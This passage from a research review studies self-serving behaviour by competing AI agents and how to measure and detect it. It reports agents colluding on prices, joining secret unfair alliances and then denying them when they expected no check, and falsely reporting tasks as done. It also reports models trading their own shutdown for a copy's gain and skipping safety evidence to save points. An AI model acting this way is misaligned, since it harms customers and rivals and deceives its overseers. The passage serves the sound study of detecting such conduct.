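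In their own experiment, 98 business students negotiated in pairs to settle a lawsuit over a road accident. One played the plaintiff, who wanted $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of case material and knew that a judge had already ruled based on it. They guessed the judge's award, with a reward for accuracy, and then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement. Each lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they failed to agree, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560.

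| Measure | Ordinary negotiation | Students first listed weaknesses in their own case |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 9 of 26 | 1 of 23 |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Listing weaknesses almost removed the bias. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had no effect, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

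The students apparently believed their biased guesses, since they would have earned more by guessing accurately, but the Rust agent knew that its proposal served its own interest. Listing weaknesses helps people who have overlooked them but would probably do little to restrain an agent that has already considered them.

The losing agents, Go and TypeScript, also behaved differently from the students. If they had shared the human bias, they should have found a speed contest unfair and insisted on tests of their own. Human bias tends to produce deadlock, but these agents reached an agreement that was probably one-sided. The losing agents may have been too ready to accept a proposal that sounded principled.

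### Sellers that match each other's prices

Agents can also reach agreements that benefit all of them at their customers' expense. Anthropic tested this in a Bertrand game, in which sellers of the same product compete on price. Each game had three to eight agents. They all paid a wholesale price of 10, and each tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one said that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

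Such an agreement is tempting to break. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 90 customers who always buy from the cheapest seller. Each earns 30 × 5 = 150 a round. A seller that cuts its price by a cent gets all 90 customers and earns about 449, but the others may respond by cutting their prices to 10 for good, which leaves no profit for anyone. If another round follows with probability δ, keeping the agreement pays when

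150/(1 − δ) > 449, so δ must be above about 2/3

With eight sellers, each one's share is smaller and the required probability rises to about 7/8. A seller can therefore have good reason to keep its price high even if it doesn't care about its rivals' profits.

Anthropic then removed every direct channel, but the agents could still see a public list of prices, and they matched each other to the penny. Anthropic calls this collusion, but exact matching can also happen in a competitive market, where sellers who keep undercutting each other all end up charging about 10. The matching would harm customers only if the common price stayed well above that, and Anthropic doesn't report the price in these games.

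The sellers may not have needed the list. Anthropic suggests that competition can disappear because agents tend to act alike, and several copies of one model may choose the same price. Hiding the list would show whether the agents were responding to one another. This matters for prevention because a rule against sharing information would have no effect on agents that reach the same price independently.

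### An offer of a secret partner

An alliance between some competitors can profit at the expense of the others, whereas a cartel of all the sellers profits at the expense of customers. The peer reviewers who underrated outsiders had no choice about joining their rings. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would join an alliance they were free to refuse.

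The experiments used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, a player puts down one to three cards face down and claims that they match a target card. Only the next player can challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge fires a simulated revolver with one bullet in six chambers and is out if it goes off. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if the river gets too polluted. Cleaning the river earns a player nothing directly. Players can also freeze a neighbour for five steps.

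The agent was offered a tool, either a private message channel or a series of strategy hints that only it and a partner would see. The basic offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. There was no penalty for refusing.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. These were GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and seven openly available models. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused.

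Many accepted offers never led to an alliance because the agents often chose a partner that refused. GPT-4.1 proposed 97% of its hint alliances to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so only 3% of its offers succeeded. DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly, and 5% of its offers succeeded. A single model that refuses can therefore protect a group, but only if the others keep choosing it.

Some of the acceptances were due to the prompt's instruction to maximise survival and points. When the researchers removed it, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek-R1's fell to 24%. But GPT-4.1 still accepted the channel every time, and Gemini and the openly available models didn't change their answers.

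#### How the wording changed the answer

Zeng and Rudzicz also offered the same tools in other words. The table shows how often three of the models accepted.

| Wording of the offer | Claude Sonnet 4.5: channel | Claude Sonnet 4.5: hints | Qwen2.5-72B: channel | Qwen2.5-72B: hints | GPT-4.1: channel | GPT-4.1: hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret and unfair (basic offer) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
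| Neutral description | 100% | 49% | 58% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| No mention of the game's designer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 52% | 100% |
| No label of "unfair" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Ethical concerns added | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neutral description still made clear that the access was private and exclusive, but it left out any mention of unfairness or of fighting other players. Both models that had refused the basic offer now accepted in many or all cases. Zeng and Rudzicz conclude that the models' refusals depended more on warning words than on what the tool did. This matters in practice because anyone who wants agents to collude has no reason to label a tool unfair.

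Accepting the neutral offer is weaker evidence of bad intent than accepting the basic one. Many games allow alliances, and an agent could reasonably regard a private channel as a permitted move. The basic offer also gave agents some reason to think the channel was allowed, because it presented the tool as the designer's choice. Removing the designer from the offer made little difference to most models, but it roughly halved GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel.

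The two models didn't accept every offer made in neutral language. When the researchers used similar wording to offer an analysis tool and a guidance tool that were open to every player, Qwen always refused both. Claude always refused the analysis tool and accepted the guidance tool 37% of the time. The models may have preferred the exclusive tools because an agent looking for an advantage has less use for a tool that its rivals can also have.

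The results for four newer models also varied by tool. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 offers.

| Model | Unfair offer: channel | Unfair offer: hints | Neutral offer: channel | Neutral offer: hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 10% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

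Opus 5 always accepted the openly unfair channel and always refused the openly unfair hints. When the prompt added that an evaluator could inspect the decision, its acceptance of the unfair channel fell to 20%. The 20% is an average over five versions of the prompt, with different player names and slightly different wording. Opus 5 accepted every time in one version and never in the other four. Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including when it said the evaluator could not see the decision.

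#### Admitting that the tool is unfair

The researchers searched 40 explanations that GPT-4.1 gave for accepting a tool and 40 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave for refusing one. GPT-4.1 described the advantage as unfair in 90% of its explanations, and Claude did so in 87.5%. GPT-4.1 mentioned winning or survival in all of its explanations, and in a quarter of them it argued that other players might get the same tool later. In 11 of its 40 refusals, Claude said it was willing to lose to keep the game fair.

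These figures show that GPT-4.1 had noticed the unfairness. But the offer had called the tool unfair, so an agent could repeat the word without thinking much about it. When the researchers removed the instruction to maximise points and asked GPT-4.1 for 20 more explanations, it refused the offer 18 times and mentioned fairness in every refusal. The model expressed similar concerns with and without the instruction, which apparently determined whether it acted on them.

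#### What the pairs did with the tools

To see how agents used the tools, the researchers ran complete games with four small open models. In Liar's Bar, the rate at which agents challenged other players fell from 97.6% to 30.7% when they had a private channel, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About 80% of their messages revealed cards, and 74% included a promise not to challenge the partner.

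Zeng and Rudzicz report that they did not prompt agents to make these promises. But one agent introduced its promise with "As per our alliance rules", so it may have interpreted the tool as requiring one. The strategy hints included instructions for partners not to challenge each other, so the partners' later cooperation partly reflects obedience.

The alliances in Cleanup hurt the other players more than they helped their members. With a private channel, the members' average score fell from 6.8 to 5.9 a game, while the other two players' fell from 5.5 to 0.3. With the hints, the members stayed at about 6.5 and the others fell from 6.2 to almost zero. Such an alliance therefore did much more to help an agent finish ahead of the others than to help it collect more apples.

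#### Denying the alliance afterwards

The researchers then asked agents running on the newer models, all of which had accepted a secret tool after a neutral offer, whether they had done so. The agent denied it in 72 of 456 cases, and in 65 of those it also kept the tool. Nearly all the denials came when the agent believed that an observer would see only its public statement and could not check the record. The threat of losing points did not consistently make denials more common.

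Sonnet 5 accounted for about 50 of the 72 denials. It also often denied accepting fair tools, so it may not have been trying to hide collusion specifically. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 sometimes denied accepting secret tools but never denied accepting fair ones, which looks more like deliberate concealment. Opus 5 never denied accepting a tool, and it was the only one of the four models that had accepted every openly unfair offer of a channel.

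## How self-serving behaviour is measured

When an agent gives a low score, leaves a request unanswered or boasts, that alone is weak evidence of self-interest, because an agent with nothing at stake might do the same. Researchers get better evidence by running the same environment with and without the competitive incentive and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. But their decisions about what to count, what to compare it with and how to word the prompt can create a difference or hide one.

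### The matched comparison

The researcher starts by defining the behaviour precisely enough that someone could find it in a log without knowing whether the agents were competing. The definition also has to say what counts as an opportunity, such as a request the agent could answer or a rival's paper it has to review. The researcher then runs the environment twice with the same agents, tasks and random events, and changes only the incentive:

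effect of the incentive = (acts ÷ opportunities with it) − (acts ÷ opportunities without it)

Language models' answers vary, so researchers repeat the pair of runs with several seeds (numbers that fix a simulation's random events).

Two simulation runs with the same random seed can still produce different events. A simulation often takes its random numbers from a single sequence, so if one agent takes an extra action that uses a number, every later draw changes. Li and colleagues avoided this in their peer-review simulation by tying each random draw to the seed, its purpose, the round and the agent. An honest conference and one that allowed underrating therefore had the same authors, the same research ideas and the same errors in how reviewers perceived each paper.

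The test of reviewing rings also measured underrating per opportunity and varied only the members' stated goal. When that goal covered only their own papers, the numerical benchmark agents showed no ring effect (underrating rates were 14% for members and 17% for others), so the payoffs can't explain why language-model members remained harsher than other reviewers.

The number of conferences matters more than the number of agents, because agents in the same conference affect each other and so aren't independent observations. In all ten conferences with the original shared goal, every DeepSeek ring member underrated more often than every reviewer outside the rings, leaving out reviewers with fewer than five chances to underrate. That consistency across conferences is more convincing than a large total from one conference.

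### A worked example

In the Energy Society, Hansen and colleagues counted collisions, in which several agents chose the same job on the same day. Over five runs per objective, collisions averaged 12.8 per run (SD 3.9) under the competitive objective and 8.6 (SD 2.3) under the cooperative one. A collision isn't self-serving in itself, but these figures are detailed enough to test whether the difference between the objectives is statistically significant.

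Welch's t-test compares the gap between two averages with the gap that chance variation between runs could produce. It doesn't assume that both groups vary equally.

t = (12.8 − 8.6) / √(3.9²/5 + 2.3²/5) = 4.2 / 2.02 ≈ 2.1

With so few runs, the p-value is about 0.08, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the objective made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about −0.7 to 9.1 collisions, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a doubling.

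The two conditions used the same five seeds, so a paired test would suit the design better. It would compare each competitive run with the cooperative run that offered the same jobs, and would therefore require the results of individual runs. Pairing helps only if runs with the same jobs tend to have similar numbers of collisions. The p-value would fall to 0.05 if the correlation between paired runs were about 0.5, but it would rise to about 0.11 if the correlation were zero, because a paired test estimates the variation from less information.

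#### Correcting for exposure

The raw counts also aren't adjusted for how often agents could collide. Under the cooperative objective, the Gemma agent was active for 23.8 days on average and attempted a job on 68% of them, or about 16 times. Under the competitive objective, it attempted a job on all 30 days. Adding up the same estimate for all five agents gives about 107 attempts per competitive run and 95 per cooperative run.

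A collision takes two agents, so the last two rows of the table use the number of pairs of agents that attempted jobs on the same day as the denominator, instead of the number of attempts. The cooperative figure is rough because it assumes that whether one agent made an attempt on a given day was unrelated to whether another did.

| Measure | Competitive | Cooperative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions per run | 12.8 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
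| Job attempts per run (estimated) | 107 | 95 | |
| Collisions per 100 attempts | 12.0 | 9.1 | 1.3 |
| Pairs attempting jobs on the same day (estimated) | 144 | 115 | |
| Collisions per 100 pairs | 8.9 | 7.5 | 1.2 |

Most of the apparent effect therefore comes from cooperating agents making fewer attempts, partly because they spent turns on donations. The other versions of the experiment support this explanation. With only six jobs a day, the raw gap was larger (17.2 collisions against 10.0, p ≈ 0.03), but the ratio per pair was again about 1.2. Without the discussion phase, agents stayed active longer and donated less, and the counts were almost equal, at 21.0 and 21.4. Hansen and colleagues also warn that fewer attempts leave fewer chances to collide.

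The correction also weakens the evidence that discussion helps competing agents avoid each other. Removing the discussion raised both the number of collisions and the number of pairs, which rose to about 230. The collision rate was 9.1 per 100 pairs without discussion, compared with 8.9 when the agents could talk.

### What the comparison holds fixed

#### The control condition

The Energy Society compares a selfish goal with a cooperative one but does not test agents without an instruction about whose energy to maximise. A difference between the two goals' results could therefore mean that the selfish goal made agents behave worse or that the cooperative goal made them unusually considerate. Testing agents without that instruction would show how much each goal contributed.

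*The Hunger Game Debate* used an ordinary debate as its control, which is better suited to measuring the effect of a competitive prompt. However, its competitive prompt combined a contest with a threat of removal, so separating their effects would require a condition with a contest but no threat.

#### The wording

Two prompts that describe the same facts can produce different behaviour. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) offered agents trades between their own interests and another model's. They called the other model the agent's "own continuation" in one condition and a "fork" in another, though both descriptions specified the same parameters and the same text in memory. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to enrich a continuation, but almost never to enrich a fork. An experiment therefore needs to test several wordings of each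 incentive.

#### Mistakes by weak models

Small models make mistakes that can look selfish. Energy Society agents produced 3.27 unusable responses per run under competition and 2.80 under cooperation, a difference much too small to explain a gap of 4.2 collisions. But the count covers only responses that broke the format or named an invalid action, so it misses valid answers in which an agent misjudged who should take which job. Researchers can look for such mistakes by asking the agent for each option's payoff, or by automating one side of an exchange, as Yadav and colleagues did to distinguish unwillingness to help from inability.

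#### One model in every role

Researchers often run every agent on the same model, which is cheap and avoids differences in ability. But agents may treat copies of themselves differently from other models. When Perrault and Wilder told Claude Fable 5.1 that its credits would count towards an evaluation reward, it valued credits earned by its own copies more than credits earned by others. A group of copies could therefore seem more cooperative than a mixed group would be, at least if the agents know or guess which model their partners run on.

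If each agent uses a different model and each model always has the same position in the group, researchers can't distinguish a model's habits from the effects of its position. Rotating the models through the positions and running both mixed-model and single-model groups would separate the two.

### Scoring by a model judge

A program can count unanswered requests but can't easily recognise a boast, so researchers usually have a language model score each text using a rubric, which is a set of definitions and examples. They then need evidence that the scores reflect the behaviour the rubric describes.

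#### Agreement with people

The usual check is to have people score some of the same texts. The share of matching verdicts can be misleading, though. If 90% of messages contain no puffery, a judge that never finds any will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge that never finds puffery scores 0, and a judge that always agrees with people scores 1.

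*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges with about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where people had compared pairs of answers, a judge with 85% raw agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Some of that gap is probably due to how ties were treated, since the 85% excludes pairs that people considered equal. With two equally common verdicts and no ties, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70.

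The same tests showed that a judge can be consistently wrong. Qwen 3 8B nearly always repeated its verdicts, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders. All 21 judges had only a very small preference for longer answers, although earlier research had found a strong one.

With a specific rubric, a model judge can agree with people nearly as well as they agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge decided whether responses showed particular undesirable behaviours. Kappa was 0.71 between the judge and the people, and 0.76 among the people.

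Agreement between human and model raters also depends on the trait. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of 300 samples of behaviour. The correlation was 0.60 for guardedness but only 0.14 for deference. Averaging the ratings for each model tested improved agreement considerably, so a judge may be good enough to compare models but unreliable on a single message. Model judges may also agree poorly with humans about flattery, which is closely related to deference.

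#### Noticing exaggeration

The most relevant test for puffery is in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They made small edits to claims that either kept the meaning the same or made the claim stronger or broader than its evidence allowed. Three people, who didn't know which version had been edited, decided whether each edit strengthened or broadened the claim. Seven judges then scored the claims.

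| Edit | How often the judges' verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Changes of format, style or word order | 3% to 8% |
| Removing a hedge such as "may" | 21% |
| Adding an intensifier such as "substantially" | 24% |
| Removing the conditions under which a result held | 38% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 45% |

The judges rarely reacted to harmless edits, but they also missed most of the substantive ones. They were worst at noticing when a claim had become more confident, which is usually how puffery changes a claim. The edits were deliberately small and concerned whether claims overreached their evidence, so an agent that calls its own essay visionary is probably easier to catch. A judge could still miss a lot of moderate exaggeration and score very well on a test that used only harmless edits.

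#### When the judge prefers its own family

Self-preference can distort a judge's scores too. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to favour their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges didn't. Using judges from a family that isn't competing avoids the most obvious conflict, and comparing several of them shows whether the result depends on the choice of judge.

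#### Errors that change the comparison

A judge that misses many boasts can still be useful if it misses them equally often in both conditions. Suppose 20% of messages contain puffery without competition and 40% with it. The judge detects a quarter of the boasts and wrongly flags 5% of the other messages. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| Figure | Without competition | With competition | Difference |
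|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that contain puffery | 20% | 40% | +20 points |
| Judge's figure if it is equally accurate in both | 9% | 13% | +4 points |
| Judge's figure if it detects only 10% of boasts under competition | 9% | 7% | −2 points |

In the middle row, the judge's scores give the right direction but only a fifth of the real effect. In the last row, they wrongly indicate that competition reduced puffery, which could happen if agents under pressure boast more subtly.

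If people label a sample of the messages, researchers can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true rate = (judge's rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the competitive messages in the middle row, this gives (0.13 − 0.05)/(0.25 − 0.05) = 0.40, which is the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) combines the correction with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in both the judge's results and the human labels.

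A study of competition needs human labels from both its competitive and its non-competitive runs, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a difference between two models answering biology questions. One judge's pass rate was 38 percentage points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones when the answers came from one model, but only 9 points higher when they came from the other. In one comparison of the two models, using a correction shared by both gave a confident result in favour of the less accurate one.

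### The price of helping another agent

Perrault and Wilder measured how much an agent would give up to help, which a count of how often it helps doesn't show. They changed the terms of a choice until the agent chose the other option. Malenfant used a similar method, varying the fee for checking a partner's case.

In the simulated environment, models earn fictional credits by completing tasks and pay 10 credits each round to keep running. A model whose balance falls below zero shuts down permanently. Each prompt offers a model two packages, which determine what it and another model will do and earn.

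The researchers measured how many credits an agent would give up to benefit another model. They had the agent choose between a package that gave the other model 40 credits and the agent nothing, and one that gave the agent 40β credits and the other model nothing. They adjusted β until the agent chose each package about half the time. At β = 1, the agent values the other model's credits as highly as its own. At β = 0.25, it will give up at most 10 credits to provide the other model with 40.

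This β is the weight λ from the payoff condition with its sign reversed. An agent should take the credits at any positive β whether it cares only about its own credits or wants the other model to do badly, so researchers can't use the menu to distinguish indifference from rivalry. To measure rivalry, they would have to offer packages in which the agent gives up some of its own credits to reduce the other's.

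In other menus, the agent's choice determined whether a model shut down. In one, an agent with 9 credits could take 1 more and stay active, or take nothing and shut down, leaving the other model with 10,000. In another, it could earn 100 credits by letting the other model shut down. In a further set of menus, both models were paid equally and only the tasks varied. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, tended to choose data annotation over tutoring, and could give up some annotation so that the other model got more of it.

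The table shows how two models chose when the other model wouldn't learn of the decision.

| What the agent could give up | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Credits | Valued the other's credits equally if it was a continuation, a fork or a model with similar goals, and less otherwise | Valued them equally for nearly every partner |
| Its own survival, to give the other 10,000 credits | Often for a continuation, almost never otherwise | Usually |
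| 100 credits, to keep the other running | More often than not, but rarely for a continuation or a model with similar capabilities | Usually, but less often for a model said to spend its resources on video games |
| Tasks it preferred | About half the time for a continuation, less often otherwise | Nearly always |

The researchers then told the agents that future partners would see their choices. GPT-5.6 Sol gave up more credits and more of the tasks it preferred, which suggests that it was generous partly to improve its reputation. Fable 5.1's choices hardly changed. GLM 5.3 behaved much like Sol.

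In the last setting, the prompt described a training evaluation that rewarded each model for the credits it accumulated, averaged over many runs. Sol and GLM became much less generous. Perrault and Wilder take this as evidence that neither model cooperates with its copies in the expectation that they will make the same choice. But the prompt defined each model's reward as its own credits, so the models may simply have followed that instruction.

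Perrault and Wilder caution that current models' behaviour changes easily with framing, so the amount an agent will give up to help may differ in other settings. Their environment also had no ranking or prize for finishing ahead. Running the same menus with and without such a prize would show how much competition reduces what an agent will give up to help.

### Choosing a measure

The best measure depends on whether researchers can know what an honest or helpful agent would have done.

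| Behaviour | Suitable measure | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted advice | Difference between the advice and the agent's private view of the rival's best option | The agent may misjudge the rival's options |
| Withholding | Truthful replies per request, with one side of the exchange automated | Agents may overlook requests or run out of turns |
| Puffery | Rubric scores from a judge checked against people in both conditions | The judge may miss subtle boasts |
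| False claims about a product | Comparison with the product's recorded quality | The prompt may suggest lying |
| Underrating | Same judge's scores for the same work, with and without a stake | The judge may recognise a rival's style |
| Self-favouring rules | Rules proposed before and after the agent learns its position | The agent may guess its position |
| Unwillingness to help | The price at which the agent stops helping | The agent may respond to the wording |

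None of these measures identifies a motive. If an agent underrates rivals only when it has something to win, the incentive evidently affects the scores it gives. But the agent could be planning to win, following what it takes to be its instructions or imitating how competitors behave in its training data. Similarly, an agent that gives another model 40 credits may care about that model, expect a favour in return or think the experimenter wants generosity.

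Perrault and Wilder try to narrow down why an agent helps by changing one reason for helping at a time, but each inference needs an assumption. For example, making an agent's choices public tests for concern about reputation only if it doesn't also make the agent think more about what is right.

The researchers also checked whether the agents' written reasoning mentioned the motives that their choices suggested. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the texts, and the researchers agreed with it in 90% of the 50 cases they reviewed. For GLM 5.3, whose full reasoning was available, most changes in behaviour came from responses that stated the relevant motive. For Sol, which provides only summaries of its reasoning, several changes occurred with almost no mention of the motive in the text. Even when the agents were told explicitly that the setting was an evaluation, GLM mentioned an evaluation or simulation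 in only 46% of its responses, Fable 5.1 in 29% and Sol almost never. A motive may therefore have influenced an agent's choice even if it doesn't appear in the agent's written reasoning.

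## Why quiet self-interest is harder to detect than open defection

Someone who runs a marketplace or a shared codebase usually sees only one deployment. They can't rerun it without the competition for comparison, so they have to judge from the record whether an agent is favouring itself. The difficulty depends mostly on how often an honest agent would do the same thing. Honest agents almost never kill a rival's program, so a few cases are enough to show that an agent is favouring itself. Defection in a labelled game is even easier to detect, because everyone knows which move is selfish. But honest agents also give bad advice and low scores, so a self-serving agent may differ only in how often it does so.

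### How many observations it takes

An observation helps to tell two kinds of agent apart if one kind is more likely to produce it than the other. Suppose a saboteur damages a rival's work on 8% of its turns, while an honest agent accidentally does something that looks the same on 0.1%. (The rates in this example are invented.) The saboteur is then 80 times as likely to do this on any given turn, and a second such act raises the ratio to 6,400. Each turn without damage is slight evidence that the agent is honest.

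Slanted advice is much weaker evidence of self-interest than open defection. If a self-serving agent slants 15% of its advice, and an honest one gives equally misleading advice 10% of the time by mistake, the self-serving agent is only 1.5 times as likely to send a misleading message.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, is the average evidence per observation. If a self-serving agent behaves in the suspicious way with probability p and an honest one with probability q, then

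KL = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

An observer might want a record that is 100 times as likely to come from a self-serving agent as from an honest one. The number of observations this takes is roughly

n ≈ ln(100)/KL

The observer needs about 17 observations to detect sabotage but about 376 to detect slanted advice, because the KL divergence is about 0.275 for sabotage and only about 0.0122 for slanted advice.

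These counts are approximate because they rely on average evidence. In 17 turns, the saboteur would strike 1.4 times on average, but about a quarter of the time it wouldn't strike at all, and the observer would have to keep watching. In 376 messages, the self-serving adviser would send about 56 misleading ones, none of which would look unusual by itself, and the honest adviser would send about 38.

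Even a likelihood ratio of 100 isn't proof that an agent slants its advice. If one agent in a thousand does so, an agent with evidence this strong against it has only about a 9% chance of being one of them.

#### When the honest rate is unknown

The formula assumes that the observer knows how often honest agents behave this way. A rough estimate of that rate is good enough for judging sabotage, but a small error in it matters a great deal for judging advice.

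| Behaviour | Self-serving agent's rate | Honest agent's rate | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 8% | 0.1% | 17 |
| Sabotage | 8% | 1% | 47 |
| Slanted advice | 15% | 10% | 376 |
| Slanted advice | 15% | 13% | about 2,700 |
| Slanted advice | 15% | 15% | No number is enough |

The count rises from 17 to 47 when the honest rate of apparent sabotage increases tenfold. It rises sevenfold when the rate of honest bad advice increases by just three percentage points. More data doesn't help an observer who has the rate wrong. If honest agents give bad advice 15% of the time and the observer believes the rate is 10%, a longer record will make the observer more certain that an honest agent is cheating.

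The observer also has to recognise misleading advice, which requires judging what the rival should have done. A checker that catches half of the misleading messages and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 11.75% of the self-serving agent's messages and 9.5% of the honest agent's. Telling the two agents apart would then take about 1,670 messages instead of 376.

### What the record leaves out

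A log contains the messages that agents sent. To identify a fact that an agent withheld, an observer has to know that the agent had it, that it mattered to the rival and that the agent had a chance to share it. An unanswered request appears in the log, but if nobody asked for the fact, the log has no entry for the omission and no total from which to calculate how often agents withhold information.

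Agents' own reports aren't reliable evidence of what they did. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a two-week trial of agents with access to email, chat and local files. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. Observers should therefore check claims about effort against system records where they exist.

Harm can also be spread too thinly for any one victim to notice. If the self-serving adviser sends its 376 messages to ten rivals, each receives about 38, of which five or six are misleading. An honest adviser would have sent each rival about four misleading messages. On average, the messages one rival receives are only 1.6 times as likely to come from a self-serving adviser as from an honest one, which is too little to justify a complaint. The ten rivals would have to pool their messages to raise that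 ratio to 100. By contrast, an agent whose release a rival has cancelled can usually find the cancellation in its own log.

The simplest way to estimate how often an honest agent errs is to compare it with other agents, but this fails when they all run on the same model. If every agent slants 15% of its advice, none stands out, and the observer may conclude that 15% is the normal rate of error. Similarly, Anthropic's sellers matched each other's prices to the penny, so nobody could tell by comparing them whether the common price was too high.

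### Selfishness when the facts are unclear

Ambiguity may make selfish choices more common as well as harder to identify. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment in which people could take $6 and leave a stranger with $1, or take $5 and give the stranger $5. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) reports that 74% chose the equal split.

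In another version, participants knew their own payoffs but not the stranger's. The $6 option was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and the $5 option would give the stranger the other amount. Participants could click a button to find out which, for free, but 44% didn't, and 86% of those took the $6. Among those who clicked and learned that taking $6 would leave the stranger with $1, only 25% took it.

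In another version of the experiment, two people chose at the same time, and a third received the low payoff only if both chose selfishly. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that each was then much more likely to choose the selfish option. Reviewers who each lower a score slightly can similarly avoid blame, since no single score may have been enough to get the paper rejected.

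Later experiments have supported the main result. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room: Illusory Preference for Fairness?* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, selfish choices rose by about 21 percentage points when people didn't know each other's politics and could avoid learning what their partner would receive.

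The motive behind quiet self-interest is less certain than the motive behind open defection. Spiekermann suggests that some people may sincerely believe that fairness demands less of them when the consequences are uncertain. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* reports that 22.5% of participants stayed ignorant when dividing money between themselves and a charity, and 20.4% did so when their own money wasn't at stake. Even in a controlled experiment, then, choosing to stay ignorant is weak evidence of selfishness.

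#### Whether models avoid finding out

A language-model agent that never checks which job suits its rival can give the rival bad advice without lying. Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, tested whether models avoid inconvenient facts, though in a setting without competitors. Four models decided whether to look at safety evidence before launching a product. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed one lost 150 and a cancelled one earned nothing.

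In a set of 50 scenarios, all four models always looked when doing so carried no point penalty and no obligations. When looking lost them 60 points, the rate fell to 18% for o3, about a third for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 72% for Claude Opus 4.8. Requiring them to fix any problem they found had much less effect. When they had this duty but faced no point penalty for looking and no threat to cancel the project, o3 still looked 86% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 96%.

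These models mostly seem to have skipped the evidence to save points, and there was little sign that they wanted to remain ignorant. This finding doesn't help an observer much, because an agent that skips checking its advice to save effort leaves the same record as one that prefers not to know. Tafveez chose some of the scenarios because the models had wavered on them before, so the rates don't estimate how often models skip such checks in general.

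### Private reasoning as evidence

Agents sometimes state their motives in their private reasoning. The Mythos 5 agent that proposed a performance contest called its own plan self-serving, and o3 agents wrote about keeping information as a bargaining chip. Honest agents should rarely write such things, so an admission can be nearly as informative as an act of sabotage.

The formula shows roughly how much admissions could help. Suppose the self-serving adviser states its motive in one in ten of its slanted messages, or 1.5% of all its messages, and an honest adviser writes something similar in one message out of 10,000. An observer who looks only for admissions then needs about 76 messages, compared with 376 for one who looks only at the advice.

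The absence of an admission is much weaker evidence than an admission. The self-serving adviser has about a one-in-three chance of writing 76 messages without admitting anything, so finding no admission in them lowers the odds that the agent is self-serving by a factor of only about three, and by less if the agent rarely writes down its motives.

A model's explanation can also emphasise factors that had little effect on its decision and leave out ones that mattered more. Tafveez asked each model for a short rationale with its decision, then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% changed Sonnet 4.6's decision in only 30% of the selected cases, although more than 90% of its rationales mentioned the increase. Presenting the evidence as a named report instead of scattered records changed 48% to 80% of the selected decisions, depending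 on the model, but only 20% to 68% of the rationales mentioned the report format. The models wrote these rationales for the experimenter, so their private reasoning might be more candid.

The model that classified the rationales for skipping the evidence found none that mentioned a wish to remain ignorant. But the classification rules gave priority to weighing costs and benefits, and every prompt supplied numbers to weigh, so this result doesn't rule out that motive.

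#### Harmful choices without acknowledgement

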